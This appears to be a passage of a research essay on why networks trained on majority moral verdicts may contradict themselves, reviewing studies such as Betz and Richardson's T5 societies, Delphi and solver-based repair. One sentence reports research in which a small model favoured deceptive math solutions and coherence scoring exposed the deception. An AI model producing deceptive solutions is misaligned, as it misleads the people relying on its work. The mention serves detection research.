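A network that predicts majorities well may not have learned the principles of majority voting. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) tested a similar possibility with election rules in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*. They trained small networks to name the winners of simulated elections from the ballots, under three standard rules. One was plurality, which picks the option that the most voters rank first.

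They then checked whether the networks respected principles that the rules always satisfy. Neutrality means that swapping candidates' names on every ballot swaps the winners' names in the same way. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who cast which ballot. One network trained on plurality named the wrong winners in only 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%.

Part of this gap comes from the test. For each election, Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried 50 ways of renaming the candidates and counted a violation if any failed. They point out that passing this test is harder than giving a single correct answer. If a network with a 4.6% error rate made its errors independently, it would fail at least once in about 90% of elections. The much lower observed violation rate suggests that its errors were concentrated in certain elections, where its answer depended on the candidates'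 names.

Training on extra elections with the names exchanged did not reliably improve neutrality more than training on the same number of new elections did. Changing the architecture worked better, because a network that averaged its representations of the ballots satisfied anonymity automatically.

These networks received every ballot as input, whereas a network trained on moral verdicts receives only a description and has to predict the votes. It would probably have at least as much trouble with such principles. For example, changing a man's name in the description might change the network's prediction, even though the majority's verdict would stay the same.

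Plurality always satisfies neutrality, so every violation of neutrality was the network's own error. But majority verdicts themselves break the linking rule, so even a network that predicted them perfectly would break it. An imperfect network can also contradict itself where the majority is consistent, and we cannot tell from its overall accuracy how many of its contradictions are of this kind.

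## Blending many consistent authors into one inconsistent model

In the outcomes discussed so far, the contradictions arose in a vote before training began. A network can also produce them itself by learning from many people who are each consistent but disagree with one another. Language models learn from the writing of many such people. If a model gives each sentence a probability close to the share of writers who would assert it, its yes-or-no answers can contradict one another, just as majority verdicts can.

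In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) propose that real language models contradict themselves partly because they blend the views of many authors, even if each author is consistent. XLM-RoBERTa, for example, places Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Nobody can test the explanation on this example, because nobody knows what each writer of the training text believed. Betz and Richardson therefore built artificial societies in which they knew every author's beliefs.

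### 120 artificial societies

Each simulated author ranks up to 200 items, which Betz and Richardson illustrate as tennis players ordered by height. An author has no opinion about players missing from its ranking. These simulated authors write in an artificial language with only two relations, "taller than" and "smaller than". Each author's texts state only comparisons from its own ranking and contain short arguments, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 9 is smaller than player 1, player 2 is taller than player 9".

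Each society had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who shared the same ranking for anywhere from none to three quarters of the players. In half of the societies, authors could state any comparison in their rankings. In the other half, they could compare only players fewer than 50 places apart, although the remaining comparisons followed from these.

Betz and Richardson created 120 societies, each of which produced 100,000 training texts with equal contributions from its authors. They trained one T5 model, a type of transformer, from random weights on each society's texts. The models learned to fill in hidden parts of a text and to continue a text from its beginning.

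The researchers measured a model's degree of belief that player 1 is taller than player 2 by hiding the word between the two names and recording the probability that the model gave to "taller". They compared this probability with the society's vote ratio, which is the average across authors when each counts as 1 if it can state the sentence, 0 if it can state the opposite, and 0.5 otherwise. If three of five authors say that player 1 is taller, one says smaller and one has no view, the vote ratio is 3.5/5, or 0.7.

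How closely the model's probability matched the vote ratio depended on how many authors had expressed a view. In the table, the mean squared deviation is the average squared gap between the two, and its square root gives a typical gap. The ranges cover societies of different sizes and both kinds of author.

| Authors able to state a view on the sentence | Mean squared deviation | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
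| More than two thirds | 0.010–0.024 | 0.10–0.15 |
| One third to two thirds | 0.038–0.122 | 0.19–0.35 |
| Some, but at most one third | 0.055–0.162 | 0.23–0.40 |
| None | 0.117–0.197 | 0.34–0.44 |

So the models came close to the vote ratio when most authors had taken a position. Even then, a gap of 0.15 can reverse the verdict on a contested comparison. In the bottom row, the vote ratio is always 0.5, so no gap can exceed 0.5. Typical gaps of 0.34 to 0.44 mean the models often gave confident answers to questions that no author had answered. Some of these answers may have been sound inferences, because authors who could state only short-range comparisons still implied the others.

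The models' probabilities were also more extreme overall than the vote ratios, except in societies with many authors who disagreed strongly. A model's confidence was therefore usually higher than the level of agreement among the authors.

### Measuring the contradictions

Any two of the sentences "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "3 is taller than 1" imply that the other is false. Betz and Richardson add the two lowest of the probabilities that the model assigns to these sentences. If the sum is more than 1, the model violates transitivity by the amount over 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 satisfy transitivity, because 0.4 + 0.5 is 0.9. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 violate it by 0.2, because 0.5 + 0.7 is 1.2.

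This test is stricter than both probabilistic coherence and logical consistency. The probabilities in the second example fail it but are coherent, because they add up to exactly 2, the maximum coherent total for the three steps of a cycle. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.85 also fail, although they round to no, yes, yes, which is consistent. Every set that rounds to yes, yes, yes fails, and so do many others.

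Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how high that is. Suppose that the three probabilities were unrelated and each was as likely to fall a given distance above one half as below it. The test would then fail in two situations:

- All three probabilities are above one half, which happens 1/8 of the time.
- Exactly one is below one half, and it is also the closest of the three to one half. This happens 3/8 × 1/3, or 1/8, of the time.

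Unrelated probabilities would violate a quarter of the constraints, and only half of those violations would produce contradictory verdicts. The worst models were close to this level. The size of the violations also matters, because probabilities that are all very near one half can violate constraints often but only by tiny amounts.

### What the correlation leaves unexplained

Betz and Richardson applied the same test to the vote ratios. Societies whose vote ratios violated more constraints tended to produce models that also violated more constraints, with a correlation of 0.54. They conclude, "for lack of an alternative explanation", that the models' inconsistency came from aggregating the authors' judgments sentence by sentence.

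With a correlation of 0.54, a straight-line relationship with the society's rate accounts for about 29% (0.54²) of the variation between models. The other 71% could come from the sentences on which few authors had a view, where the models differed most from the vote ratios.

Disagreement among authors makes vote ratios clash, but it may also make a body of text harder to learn. The correlation could then come from learning errors unrelated to those clashes. A more direct test would check whether a model violates transitivity on the same triples of players as its society, not just at a similar overall rate.

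The vote ratio can also make a single consistent author look inconsistent when the author can't state some of its beliefs. Suppose an author ranks three players 40 places apart and can state only comparisons of fewer than 50 places. Its vote is 1 for "the first is taller than the second" and 1 for "the second is taller than the third". The first and third are 80 places apart, so the author can't compare them, and its vote for "the third is taller than the first" is 0.5. These votes violate the constraint by 0.5. Some of the inconsistency measured in the societies with restricted authors may therefore have nothing to do with disagreement.

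Where authors could state every comparison, a single author's votes never violate the constraint, and the society's vote ratios are always coherent.

### Training a model on its own inferences

In the second part of the experiment, Betz and Richardson trained each model further on text that it had generated. Each run had 600 steps, and every step worked as follows:

1. They built 200 prompts from sentences to which the model gave a high probability.
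2. The model generated five continuations of each prompt.
3. They kept the continuations that the model scored highest and that had at least six well-formed sentences.
4. They hid the relation words in those sentences and trained the model to restore them.

In the more diverse societies with 15 authors who could state only short-range comparisons, this cut the models' violation rate from about 15% to under 4%. It also reduced the average degree of violation. Further training on the authors' original texts did not help comparably, so extra training on the same material alone does not explain the gain.

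This probably happened because the models had learned to continue arguments. A model could start from two comparisons it rated as probable and generate a conclusion it had rated as improbable when asked directly. Training on that conclusion then raised its probability. The generated texts contained far more sentences that followed from earlier ones than sentences that contradicted them, and the models sometimes generated sentences they would have rated as improbable.

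In societies with restricted authors, however, self-training may have both settled disagreements between authors and filled in comparisons that the authors believed but never stated. Betz and Richardson report larger improvements in these societies than in the others, which is consistent with self-training filling in unstated comparisons. The fall from 15% to under 4% is therefore not a pure measure of how well self-training resolves discursive dilemmas.

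They compare the process to reflective equilibrium, the method associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls in which a person adjusts particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Their version deliberately requires only small, local revisions that make the whole more consistent and eventually settle down. The models' probabilities did change less and less as training continued.

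If a model could do this with moral verdicts, the result would depend on which claims it started from. It would generate "he acted wrongly" from the claims that the man who did not help had a duty to help and that nothing outweighed it. It would generate "another duty outweighed it" from the claims that he had that duty and did not act wrongly. Because the prompts come from high-probability sentences, the verdict held with least confidence would probably change.

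Betz and Richardson's 2023 follow-up with 60 models confirmed that self-training reduces transitivity violations. Before self-training, some models violated more than 15% of the constraints, but this figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because the follow-up uses the more lenient test that multiplies the premises' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.6 for each premise and 0.4 for the conclusion pass this test because 0.4 exceeds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but rounding them gives the inconsistent verdicts yes, yes, no. An improvement on this test does not guarantee consistent verdicts.

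The follow-up also tested whether a model accepts a conclusion when the prompt already contains the premises. On average, the models did poorly and self-training did not help. Most failures involved conclusions that the model rated very improbable without the premises. Stating the premises nearly always raised the conclusion's probability, but not always enough to overcome a very low initial rating. If the same holds for moral questions, reminding a model of both premises about the man might not change a firm verdict that he did nothing wrong.

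Betz and Richardson then tried to change one belief that all the authors had shared. Models that continued self-training adopted the new sentence and mostly kept their other beliefs consistent with it, although in some models violations became slightly more frequent but smaller on average. When they trained models on the new sentence alongside their old beliefs, without self-training, the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled. Developers who correct only one moral verdict could cause similar inconsistencies, because the correction does not automatically change related verdicts.

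### Why greater coherence need not mean better answers

None of these experiments has a correct ranking of the players, so they can't show whether self-training moves a model towards the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when it might do so. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under an existing model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on through the set. A set scores highly when its answers make one another predictable. This measure differs from both probabilistic coherence and logical consistency, though a model that has learned a linking rule should give contradictory sets a low score.

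The most coherent set of answers can differ from the set of individually most likely answers. In the example of the three judges, suppose the existing model gives each judge's complete set of answers a probability of 1/3. The most likely answers to the individual questions are then yes, yes and no, each with a probability of 2/3. But no judge gave that combination, so its joint probability is zero, and the method would instead choose one judge's complete set. This removes the contradiction but gives no reason to prefer Judge A, who condemns the man, to Judges B and C, who do not.

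Finding the most coherent set of answers to many questions directly would take too long, so Qiu and colleagues repeatedly pick one question and sample a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. They show that debate between two copies of a model has the same structure as this procedure, and that training a model on its own outputs is closely related to it.

They also prove that, among methods that favour answers with a short description, the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy comes from using the model that most closely approximates the process behind the data. In practice, they take this to be a pretrained language model. They caution that a method with the best such guarantee can still do worse than others on typical problems, and they did not compare this method with the alternatives.

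Their experiments give some reason to think that coherence can be a sign of truth. On school mathematics problems, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on held-out questions. In another test, a very small model assigned higher probability to deceptive solutions to mathematics problems than to honest ones when each was scored separately. But honest solutions to related problems made one another easier to predict than deceptive solutions did, which made the deception detectable.

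But in early runs of optimizing coherence, the small model's answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set. Qiu and colleagues suspect these answers were coherent but poor. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers without reference to the current ones.

They reject the objection that the method would settle on any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory, arguing that a pretrained model already assigns most such falsehoods a low probability. They do not settle whether this is enough to identify one best set of answers. The defence is weaker for moral questions, because a pretrained model's probabilities reflect what people have written about morality, so a mistaken outlook that many writers share could score very well. Krestnikov's networks likewise showed no preference for correct mathematics over most false rules that were applied consistently.

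Simulations of human-style reflective equilibrium show that agents can each reach a consistent position and still disagree. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) simulated agents who adjusted their judgments and a theory until the two fitted together. The judgments concerned seven sentences connected by randomly generated arguments. He compared 2,444 pairs of agents who faced the same arguments but started with different judgments, and who each reached exactly one fully satisfactory equilibrium. Only 648 pairs (27%) reached the same one.

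In one of Freivogel's examples, the agent starts with three moral judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and a bystander must not push someone in front of the trolley to save five. The agent ends up with the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, so it gives up the judgment about diverting the trolley. The result is consistent, but many people would instead look for a principle that kept all three judgments.

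### One author in context, many authors without it

A model trained on many authors can be more consistent within one text than across separate questions. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) reports training a small network on an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author, with each article by a single author. Type A and type B authors each had a coherent set of beliefs, while type O authors did not. When the network generated new documents, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and 36% only with a type O author. Two documents could contradict each other even if each was consistent with itself, because the network had in effect picked a different author for each. Given suitable context, it could imitate a particular author.

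The three judges show how context could change a model's verdicts. Suppose a model learned each judge's answers perfectly and, before reading the prompt, treated all three judges as equally likely. Each statement in the prompt would then rule out the judges who would reject it, and the model would average the remaining judges' answers.

| What the prompt states | Judges who fit | Duty to help? | Not outweighed? | Acted wrongly? |
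|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| He had a duty | A, B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Another duty outweighed it | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| He had a duty and nothing outweighed it | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He did not act wrongly | B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

When the three questions are asked separately, the model answers yes, yes and no. When the prompt states both premises, the model answers that he acted wrongly, because those premises rule out every judge except Judge A. So the verdict on the same man depends on what comes before the question, even though the model follows one precise rule for combining the judges. An actual model would follow that rule only approximately. In the follow-up by Betz and Richardson, swapping two sentences in the prompt could change a model's probabilities, which should not happen in an exact mixture of this kind. Self-training reduced the effect.

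This makes an incoherent mixture of authors hard to distinguish from a model that predicts the majority view. On questions where most authors had expressed a view, the T5 models came close to predicting the vote, at least when each question was asked in isolation. The two would differ in longer contexts. If the prompt expresses one judge's opinion, a model that predicts majorities should keep predicting them, whereas a mixture of authors should shift towards that judge's views.

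Researchers often describe large language models as mixtures of personas, meaning sets of traits and values that persist across a speaker's texts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that training might produce personas because a model can predict text more easily if it can infer who is speaking. It also relays the hypothesis that later training builds an assistant's character from fragments of many speakers, which could leave the assistant with a patchwork of values that nobody chose. *R²A* (2026) expresses a similar idea mathematically, as an average over possible personas whose weights depend on the task and context. These frameworks would explain shifting verdicts, but they don't measure moral contradictions.

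*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence by studying directions in a network's internal numbers that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, an openly documented language model, these directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and most could still steer the model's behaviour after the training that turned it into an assistant. None of the four traits studied is a position on a linked set of moral questions.

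Instructing a model to adopt a persona can greatly change what it emphasizes while leaving much of its style intact. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia articles on the same subjects under different political personas. The articles' outlines had almost no section headings in common, and the left-leaning and conservative personas gave prominence to different people. The frequencies of common function words, such as "the" and "of", barely changed.

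But naming a persona does not guarantee consistent answers. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance, and compared their responses across tasks such as surveys, essays and conversations. Consistency varied with the persona and the model, and was higher with more structured tasks and more context. Extra context may help by narrowing the range of possible speakers, but the study did not test this explanation.

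A model may also be more consistent than the person it is meant to imitate. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes personas with views that do not usually go together, such as social liberalism and support for military spending. The model often reduced such a persona to a more uniform outlook. The paper suggests that this happens because training objectives penalize contradiction and because most people in the data have ideologically aligned views. The views in this example do not logically conflict, so the model was replacing an unusual combination with a stereotype. A prompt that describes Judge B might similarly produce a familiar type of moralist instead of Judge B.

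### What changes when the labels are majority verdicts

The artificial models learned from authors' own texts, but a network trained only on majority labels never receives any judge's complete answers. If the training labels for the man who did not help are yes, yes and no, then context cannot lead the network to reproduce Judge A's answers, because the data does not contain them as a set.

A language model fine-tuned on majority verdicts falls between these cases. Its earlier training included texts by many individuals, and the new labels add contradictions that may not exist in any one person's views. The model might give the majority's verdict when a question looks like the fine-tuning examples and an individual writer's verdict when the same question comes up in a longer discussion. No experiment described here tests this combination of training data.

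The authors' texts also included worked inferences, from which the models learned how one comparison follows from others. A list of moral questions with yes-or-no labels contains no such inferences, so a network trained only on that list could not generate the chains of reasoning that self-training depends on, although a pretrained language model might.

The artificial authors disagreed much more than people usually do about morality. The median agreement within a society was 0.055, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Cycles are probably much rarer among people's moral comparisons, so the violation rates of 15% or 20% do not carry over. The language also did not contain premises and conclusions like those about the man who did not help. A model trained on people's moral verdicts may still work the same way, learning how often people assert each sentence and giving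 contradictory verdicts when someone asks about the sentences one at a time.

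## What is known about models trained on real moral verdicts

Developers have trained several networks on people's moral verdicts, but no researchers appear to have published an experiment in which they chose the verdicts because they were jointly inconsistent. Nor does anyone seem to have published tests that ask current language models linked sets of three moral questions. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns one well-documented model, Delphi, and its datasets.

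### From many judges to one label

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model that predicts people's verdicts on everyday situations. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines about 1.7 million examples from five earlier datasets.

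| Source dataset | Share of the Norm Bank | Where a label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 87% | Crowdworkers write rules of thumb, each containing a judgment |
| Moral Stories | 9% | Crowdworkers write one action that follows a norm and one that breaks it |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2% | Annotators mark online posts as offensive or lewd |
| Scruples | 2% | Annotators pick the less ethical of two actions |
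| ETHICS | 1% | Short scenarios that avoid controversy have a yes-or-no label |

The Norm Bank mostly records the views of single crowdworkers, not majority verdicts. Social Chemistry has 292,000 rules of thumb and 365,000 sets of annotations, so if every rule has at least one set, at least three quarters of the rules have only one. In Moral Stories, the label isn't put to a vote because the writer already knows whether an action is supposed to be right or wrong. Since different people answer different questions, the Norm Bank's labels can contradict one another simply because those people disagree. Jiang and colleagues did use majority votes to test the model, with three evaluators rating whether each of 1,000 written answers was acceptable.

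Few of these datasets preserve differences of opinion. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Are You the A-hole?* that Scruples does, because it draws on an online forum where many people judge the same story. Jiang and colleagues also kept differing answers when they trained Delphi+, an improved version of Delphi. They chose 78,131 questions that users had put to Delphi, asked at least three annotators about each, and turned the answers into separate training examples. For those questions, the training target is in effect the share of annotators who gave each answer.

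The ETHICS dataset deliberately leaves out divisive cases such as mercy killing, so it is poorly suited to finding discursive dilemmas, which require substantial disagreement.

Some examples in these datasets are linked, but not in a way that could reveal contradictory majorities:

- For the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues turned rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into opposites such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". They labelled the first yes and the second no, so the two labels always agree.
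- Parts of ETHICS consist of groups of four or five scenarios that differ by small edits. A model scores only if it gets a whole group right, but no logical rule derives one label in a group from the others.
- The comparisons in Scruples could form a cycle, but only if annotators had compared each pair among the same three actions.

None of the five datasets contains separate questions about two premises and the conclusion that depends on them, so researchers cannot use them to count how often majorities contradict themselves on questions like those about the man who did not help.

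The ETHICS groups can also make a model look more inconsistent than it is. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Delphi got every scenario right in 55.6% of the justice groups. A model that judged about 86% of single scenarios correctly and made its errors at random would get the same result.

### Contradictions in Delphi's answers

Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples, but Jiang and colleagues also report some inconsistent answers. Delphi classified practising the drums as acceptable at 12:00 or 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It classified torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as acceptable, and genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as acceptable.

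Only some of these verdicts contradict each other. The verdicts on drumming are compatible, because a noise rule could start at 12:20, even if that time is arbitrary. The verdicts on the cat contradict each other if both phrases describe the same act. The verdicts on genocide contradict each other if we assume, as almost everyone would accept, that creating jobs cannot excuse genocide.

Two majority verdicts from one group of consistent judges never contradict each other, so majority voting cannot explain the verdicts on the cat, or why a model would accept both a statement and its negation. A contradiction between two verdicts must have another cause, such as the network interpreting a phrase poorly or the labels coming from different people. A contradiction that only appears across three verdicts could come from majority voting, or equally from those other causes.

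Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that networks often have no mechanism to enforce consistency, and that Delphi has particular trouble with numbers and paraphrases. Delphi handles opposites much better. On statements made from rules and their opposites, it was right 98.0% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. This is not a strict test of negation, because an act can be neither kind nor rude.

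A model is not always wrong to change its answer when the wording changes. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements, but only 0.2% when they said that people "should have" the right. The first wording can be read as a claim about the world as it is, so someone could reasonably reject it and accept the second.

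Betz and Richardson mention another contradiction, in which Delphi gives a negative verdict on each option in a choice involving a cat and a dog. This is a contradiction only if some option must be permissible, which a believer in genuine moral dilemmas would deny. Even if some option must be permissible, a vote could not produce such verdicts with only two options, because there are only two verdicts. With a third option, such as doing nothing, three judges could each permit a different option and condemn the other two, so a majority would condemn each option. But since most of the Norm Bank's labels did not come from votes, Delphi's answers are weak evidence of a discursive dilemma in either case.

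### Must such a model contradict itself?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that any model of this kind must be inconsistent. In their view, calling an act wrong means saying how the world ought to be, so a system that outputs moral verdicts makes prescriptions, whatever its developers intended. Researchers describing a population expect to find conflicting verdicts, but a set of prescriptions cannot accommodate them. Talat and colleagues conclude that praising the diversity of Delphi's training data amounts to arguing that an ideal moral model should contradict itself.

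A network trained on the verdicts of people who disagree can still be consistent, because it gives one answer to each question and its answers to different questions can fit together. It might reproduce one judge's views, or those of the middle judge if the judges line up from strict to lenient. For its answers to contradict one another, something more must be true, for example that it follows the majority on each linked question and that people divide as the three judges do in the discursive dilemma. The dilemma therefore supports a weaker claim, that such a model may be inconsistent even if everyone it learned from was consistent.

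Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average verdict as the correct one. Averaging many guesses of an ox's weight works because someone can weigh the ox, but moral questions have no such check. Majorities can also hold unjust views, such as the hostility to Roma people that is common in parts of Europe. This objection would apply even if majority verdicts never contradicted one another.

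In a revision that responds to critics of the first release, Jiang and colleagues defend Delphi as a descriptive model. They distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad", which describes opinion, from "abandoning babies is bad", which prescribes. If Delphi's answers describe opinion, its "yes", "yes" and "no" about the man who did not help are compatible, and the charge of inconsistency fails.

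The defence is weaker once someone acts on the answers. Delphi outputs "it's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion that is. Jiang and colleagues also used its scores to choose the most morally acceptable continuation of a story. This use treats the answers as verdicts on the acts themselves, so contradictions between them matter again.

### Repairing verdicts with a solver

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, present a system called Delphi-Hybrid that looks for contradictions and removes them. It uses maximum satisfiability, a method for finding the answers that satisfy as many constraints as possible when no answers satisfy them all. In the weighted form, some constraints count more than others. The system works as follows:

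1. It paraphrases a situation and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi judges the situation, the paraphrases and the parts. Rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill", supply further verdicts.
3. The system marks each pair of verdicts that conflict.
4. A solver discards some verdicts to remove conflicts while keeping as much total weight as possible. Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have three times the weight of the others.
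5. The majority of the remaining verdicts decides the answer.

The system's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult, morally charged questions from users and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. Some loss on the Norm Bank is to be expected if making verdicts consistent means overriding labels, but mistakes in the added rules could also have caused it. Each constraint connects only two verdicts, so the system can catch conflicting verdicts on paraphrases but cannot express the rule that two premises together imply a conclusion.

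Munir and colleagues apply weighted maximum satisfiability to people's comments instead of a model's verdicts. They selected 600 posts on which commenters disagreed strongly, from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to extract four yes-or-no judgments from each comment: whether the poster caused harm, intended it, showed empathy and apologized. The model also rated five aspects of each comment's reasoning from 1 to 5.

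These ratings determine how much a comment counts. For harm and intent, its weight is

(justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

For empathy and apology, the ratings for ethical principle and fairness replace the two in brackets. Weights can range from 2 to 50. The solver chooses the four answers that go against the smallest total weight of comments, and a fixed table turns them into a verdict:

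| Solver's answers | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No harm | The poster was not in the wrong |
| Intentional harm | The poster was in the wrong |
| Accidental harm, with empathy or an apology | Nobody was in the wrong |
| Accidental harm, with neither | Everyone was in the wrong |

The result differed from the forum's own verdict in 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%. A verdict can change without a majority having contradicted itself, so this is not the rate at which majorities are logically inconsistent. The forum's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, which may not be the most common label. The solver's answers depend on a language model's ratings of quality, and the posts were unusually divisive. Commenters might also reject the table, which comes from Munir and colleagues, for instance because they think some intentional harm is justified.

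Munir and colleagues add no constraint that connects one of the four questions to another, so the solver picks the side with more weight on each. Adding up the weights would give the same four answers. The method is therefore a weighted version of the premise-based procedure, and the table makes the verdict consistent with the premises.

This suggests another explanation for one of their findings. Most changed verdicts went from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong", which Munir and colleagues attribute to giving careful comments more weight. But consider three comments of equal weight:

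- The first finds intentional harm and blames the poster.
- The second finds accidental harm followed by an apology, and does not blame the poster.
- The third finds bad intent but no actual harm, and does not blame the poster.

A majority finds harm and a majority finds intent, so the verdict deduced from the table is that the poster is to blame, although two of the three commenters disagree. The votes on the man who did not help had the same pattern. Because blame requires both harm and intent, this kind of conflict always makes the deduced verdict harsher than the majority's verdict. Some of the 372 changes may have arisen this way, but counting them would require comparing each commenter's label with the four judgments in the same comment.

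The evidence that the solver's verdicts match human judgment is also limited. Three reviewers assessed 50 posts without knowing the forum's labels, and they agreed with the solver 86% of the time. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 93%. Munir and colleagues treat the result as a check that the verdicts are not just artefacts of their method. They don't report how often the reviewers agreed with the forum's labels, so the 86% doesn't show that the solver matched the reviewers better than the forum did.

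Moral judgments can also be combined without voting on verdicts. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pools language models' judgments on 42,501 dilemmas from the same forum, giving more weight to models that its statistical method rates as reliable. The method gives each dilemma a collective score under each of five moral theories. It never compares the scores of linked questions, so it could produce contradictions, as a vote does.

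Another proposal, from work on the Moral Machine, a project that collected opinions on what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents, is to fit a linear formula to each person's preferences and then average the formulas. If the averaged formula gives each outcome a score, it cannot rank three outcomes in a cycle. But Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging in this way can be unfair to minorities. In a population of two groups, the smaller one wins less than its proportional share of the contested cases even when everyone reports their preferences honestly. If people misreport their preferences to get their way, the majority wins every contested case whenever the reports settle into a stable pattern (a pure-strategy equilibrium).

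### What pretraining changes

The networks in the main arithmetic experiments started from random weights, but a network that answers moral questions usually starts as a language model, which has already learned some logic and many moral opinions from pretraining on text.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on only 0.1% of its examples, or roughly 1,400, and 93.2% when trained on all of them. The other 99.9% of the labels added just over six percentage points, so most of what Delphi needed to predict the labels must have been in the model before it was trained on them.

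A model's earlier training matters most when labels are scarce. Delphi began as UNICORN, a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues also trained plain T5 on the whole Norm Bank, and its accuracy was practically the same as Delphi's. But after fine-tuning on only 100 examples about justice, plain T5 got 33.9% of the groups right, UNICORN 47.6% and Delphi 55.6%.

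Pretraining alone only partly reproduced the crowdworkers' verdicts. GPT-4, now an old model, matched 79.5% of them with no examples in its prompt. Part of the gap may reflect unfamiliarity with how the dataset is labeled, since GPT-3, an even older model, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when given 30 examples.

If a pretrained model already answers linked questions consistently, a few contradictory labels might not change that if fine-tuning is short. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each premise about the man who did not help and 0.8 to the conclusion that he acted wrongly. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on each answer's log-odds equals the gap between the model's probability and the label. For the labels yes, yes and no, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so training at first pushes eight times as hard on the conclusion as on either premise.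 If training stops early, the model may still condemn the man, which would be settlement. If it continues, the model will probably learn the contradictory label.

A different model might start with a high score for the duty, but only 0.2 for the claim that nothing outweighed it and 0.1 for the conclusion. Training would then push hardest on the score for the second premise. If training stopped early, this model's verdicts would excuse the man and be just as consistent. Which label a network overrides may therefore depend on what it learned before it was trained on any of the labels.

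Pretraining could also make majority prediction easier, because language models learn from many texts about what people think. But Russo and colleagues found that language models estimate opinion worst on evenly divided cases, which are also the most likely to produce contradictory majorities. The wording of the training questions may also influence whether a model learns to judge the man or to predict what others would say about him. Delphi's yes-or-no labels represent whether society in general agrees with a statement, which fits prediction better.

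Delphi+, which kept differing answers to the same question, comes closest to a test of conflicting moral labels in a pretrained model. It was about as accurate as Delphi on the Norm Bank and rejected fewer of the statements about human rights (0.68% compared with 1.30%). However, the questions added to its training data concentrated on gender, race and other social identities, which may explain the improvement better than keeping the differing answers does. Delphi+ also did not test conflicts between answers to linked questions.

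## How to tell which outcome occurred

No published experiment appears to have distinguished these outcomes for moral verdicts. A researcher with the judges' individual votes could do so by training networks on three versions of the labels and comparing how the networks behave. The tests this requires have each worked on images, arithmetic or logic puzzles, but apparently nobody has combined them or applied them to linked moral questions.

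### Three training sets

Each training case is a short description followed by three questions: whether the person had a duty, whether no other duty outweighed it, and whether the person acted wrongly. The same judges must answer all three, because otherwise the vote shares can contradict one another. The table shows one possible composition of 1,000 linked triples.

| Labels | Main set | Clean control | Flipped control |
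|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| yes, no, no | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| no, yes, no | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| no, no, no | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| yes, yes, no | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the main set, the 100 contradictory triples come from real majority votes. The clean control replaces them with 100 more cases labelled yes, yes, yes. The flipped control uses the same cases as the clean control, but the researcher changes the conclusion to no in a random 100 of the 400 cases labelled yes, yes, yes.

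The main set and the flipped control therefore contain the same labels in the same numbers, and differ only in which cases have contradictory labels. In the main set, these are cases that divided the judges in a particular way, which the description may reveal, while nothing in the flipped control's descriptions reveals which cases they are. Flipping labels anywhere in the data would give a worse comparison, because changing the first answer in "yes, no, no" leaves a consistent triple, and some other changes produce contradictions that consistent judges could never reach by voting.

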